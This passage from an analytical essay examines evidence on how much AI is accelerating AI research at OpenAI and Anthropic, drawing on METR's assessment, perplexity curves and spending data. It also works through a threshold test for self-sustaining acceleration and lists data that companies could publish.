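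That estimate rests on researchers' opinions about a hypothetical trade. If they imagined falling back on older agents rather than having none, the speed-up from agents as a whole is more than 1.2 times. Still, people who say they work several times faster might be expected to give up more than 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents.

A more direct measure of research output is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the prediction error of the company's models on a fixed set of data. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. It began falling much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it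 says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

The curve is an awkward baseline for measuring acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that it hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Almost any improvement after that looks steep. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it held back only a small amount of data for the test. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the shape.

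### Capability growth at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement appeared on 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central results. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

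METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the speed-up from AI would be about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure when they moved their forecasts to 2027. METR's staff learned that AI mostly assists researchers and still does little research entirely on its own.

Anthropic had reported earlier in 2026 that it saw no sustained doubling of progress. METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

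Anthropic's later estimates rose quickly. Its documentation gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. METR's figure therefore depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

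The measured speed-up also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI also accounts for 80% of that speed-up, its contribution is only about 1.3 times.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say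 exactly how much". He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap.

### Other explanations for the faster growth

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because training compute did not start growing faster. But companies can also spend more on experiments, data and researchers. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

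AI companies have had more money to spend on those inputs. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Customers pay because AI has become more useful, so some of the extra spending is also a result of AI. The models already include that effect in the spending loop, so a forecaster who also credits it to the software loop counts it twice.

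Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Naam thinks catching up explains much of the company's public acceleration, and it would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies. A company that is behind can copy ideas its rivals have already shown to work, but it loses that advantage when it reaches the front. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like acceleration.

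The index may also exaggerate, because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI companies can train for those most easily. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising code, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and they think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first. If that is happening, the index is a fair guide to AI's use in algorithm research but a poor guide to how soon AI could do every job.

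Public models show less of a speed-up. Index scores at the frontier have risen steadily for years, and someone looking only at released models could argue, as thezvi acknowledges, that Claude Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. METR's tests of public models are becoming less useful for settling the question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), notes in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

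### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

The growth rates show how fast progress is now. They don't show whether it would keep speeding up without more people and chips. For that, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research, r, to 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use data on past models to estimate the last term. Every 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 6.5 points, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does.

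The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Suppose a new model scores one point higher, and its help raises research effort by 15%. With r at 1, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. That adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one point, to a later model's score, which raises research effort by another 15%. If each point raised research effort by 9% instead, the later model would gain only 0.6 of a point, the next gain would be smaller, and the acceleration would fade.

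For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

### Where the 9% comes from

No study has measured how much research productivity rises with each index point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from two dates. The first is February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up then, which METR's trial supports. For the later date they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, and for the rise in capability they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

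They regard the fourfold gain as very likely too high, which makes the result a reassuring one. But a change in any of the inputs can move it a long way:

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| Uplift of 2 times instead of 4 | 4% | 15% |
| Uplift of 4 times, but only for labour, at a third of research spending | 3% | 15% |
| Uplift of 12 times, over the same 16 points | 16% | 15% |
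| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (r = 0.83) | 9% | 19% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year (r = 2.1) | 9% | 7% |

The third row is probably the fairest correction to the published figure. The test concerns total research effort, but the staff were describing their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that total effort rises less than that. The fourth row uses the Slack polls, which were about a newer model. If that model scores 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the gain per point is 12%.

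The last row worries forecasters because it keeps the modest uplift and changes only the estimate of how fast algorithms have been improving, yet progress still crosses the threshold.

An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent rise. Suppose AI raised engineers' output to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, and to 4 times the original level over the last six. The gain would average 9% a point, but it would be 4% a point over the first ten and 16% a point over the last six. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

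METR's November pilot comes close to measuring the recent gain directly, since it compares two models on the same task. A speed-up of 1.8 times would meet the 15% condition if Claude Fable 5 scored less than about 4 points above Claude Opus 4.6. If labour makes up only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about 1.3 points. Since a single well-defined optimisation task overstates how much AI helps research, the result is consistent with either meeting or missing the condition.

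### Two other ways to estimate the same number

Cunningham and colleagues describe another method, which uses spending instead of staff surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much a little more AI labour adds to research. Multiplying that share by γ, the value of one index point relative to running more copies of the AI, gives the gain per index point. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3.

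With a γ of 0.3, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI before each point added 15%, and with a γ of 0.15 it would have to spend all of it. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but it is rising fast. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, and OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. If a company spent as much on running AI as on wages, and experiments took the other half of the budget, the AI share would be 25% and each point would add 4% to 8%. This method therefore puts companies further below the threshold than the 9% does, as long as the old estimates of γ still hold.

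Both routes leave out research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts and relates their skill to the Epoch index. The fit needs separate lines before and after GPT-5.2, a sign that the relationship has changed recently. The paper also considers a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. Progress in such a laboratory would sustain itself if γ exceeded about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. The old range for γ includes values above and below 0.21, so self-sustaining acceleration after full automation is possible but not established.

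Some evidence suggests that AI's research taste is improving. Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. However, companies' own documents show that AI still fails most complex debugging problems, although it beats people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems.

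### What the models implied for late 2026

In Kwa's equations, with every parameter in the middle of its range, the share of tasks automated, f, rises from about 38% in January to about 56% by November. Each remaining task then gets 2.3 times as much human labour as it would without AI, which makes software progress about 1.2 times as fast, or 1.3 times if labour has the highest weight in Kwa's range.

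| Estimate | What it describes | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's equations, November 2026 | Software progress | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| OpenAI's researchers, from the trades they would accept | Research input | 1.2 |
| METR at Anthropic, counting other companies' models | Capability growth | 1.3 |
| METR at Anthropic, main estimate | Capability growth | 1.7 |

A forecaster has to convert the last two rows before comparing them with the first, because capability also grows when companies buy more computation, and METR found no acceleration in the growth of computation. If computation supplied half of past capability growth, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast to make total growth 1.7 times as fast, and 1.6 times as fast to make it 1.3 times as fast.

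Kwa's model fits neither well. With his middle exponent for labour, a speed-up of 2.4 times would take about 65 times as much labour on each remaining task, which means an f of 98%. That is incompatible with a company whose AI leads a quarter of the work. With Davidson's parallelisation penalty of two-thirds in place of Kwa's exponent, a speed-up of 2.4 times needs an f of about 73%, and 1.6 times needs about 50%. So either labour matters much more to research than Kwa assumes, or AI adds considerably more on its tasks than the minimum, or AI contributed less to the speed-up at Anthropic than METR believes.

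The speed-up also surprised people outside AI Futures Project. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record at predicting events) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

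However, Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of tasks that AI can do alone more than a hundredfold compared with real work inside the companies. A model can underestimate the speed-up and still overestimate task length if most of the speed-up comes from AI working alongside people, as METR heard at Anthropic. In that case, a model that calculates the speed-up from time horizons links the two incorrectly, even if each number is right for what it measures.

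### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would narrow these gaps. For algorithms, they want the training compute of models released since 2024, and measurements of algorithmic progress at several scales to show how much of that progress remains without more chips. Besides staff numbers and total research budgets, they ask companies to break down their spending on experiments and on running AI researchers by type of work and over time. They also ask companies to publish what they spend on data, for which hardly any estimates exist.

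They know least about the term for the effect of better AI on research. The ideal evidence would be a randomised trial of what extra capability adds, and METR's November pilot is a small step towards one. They would also like to see how AI performs alone on real problems in training language models, and how results change as a company spends more on agents, people or both.

A cheap substitute for randomised trials comparing labour and compute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. OpenAI has asked a similar question about giving up staff or compute, and could add these questions at little cost.
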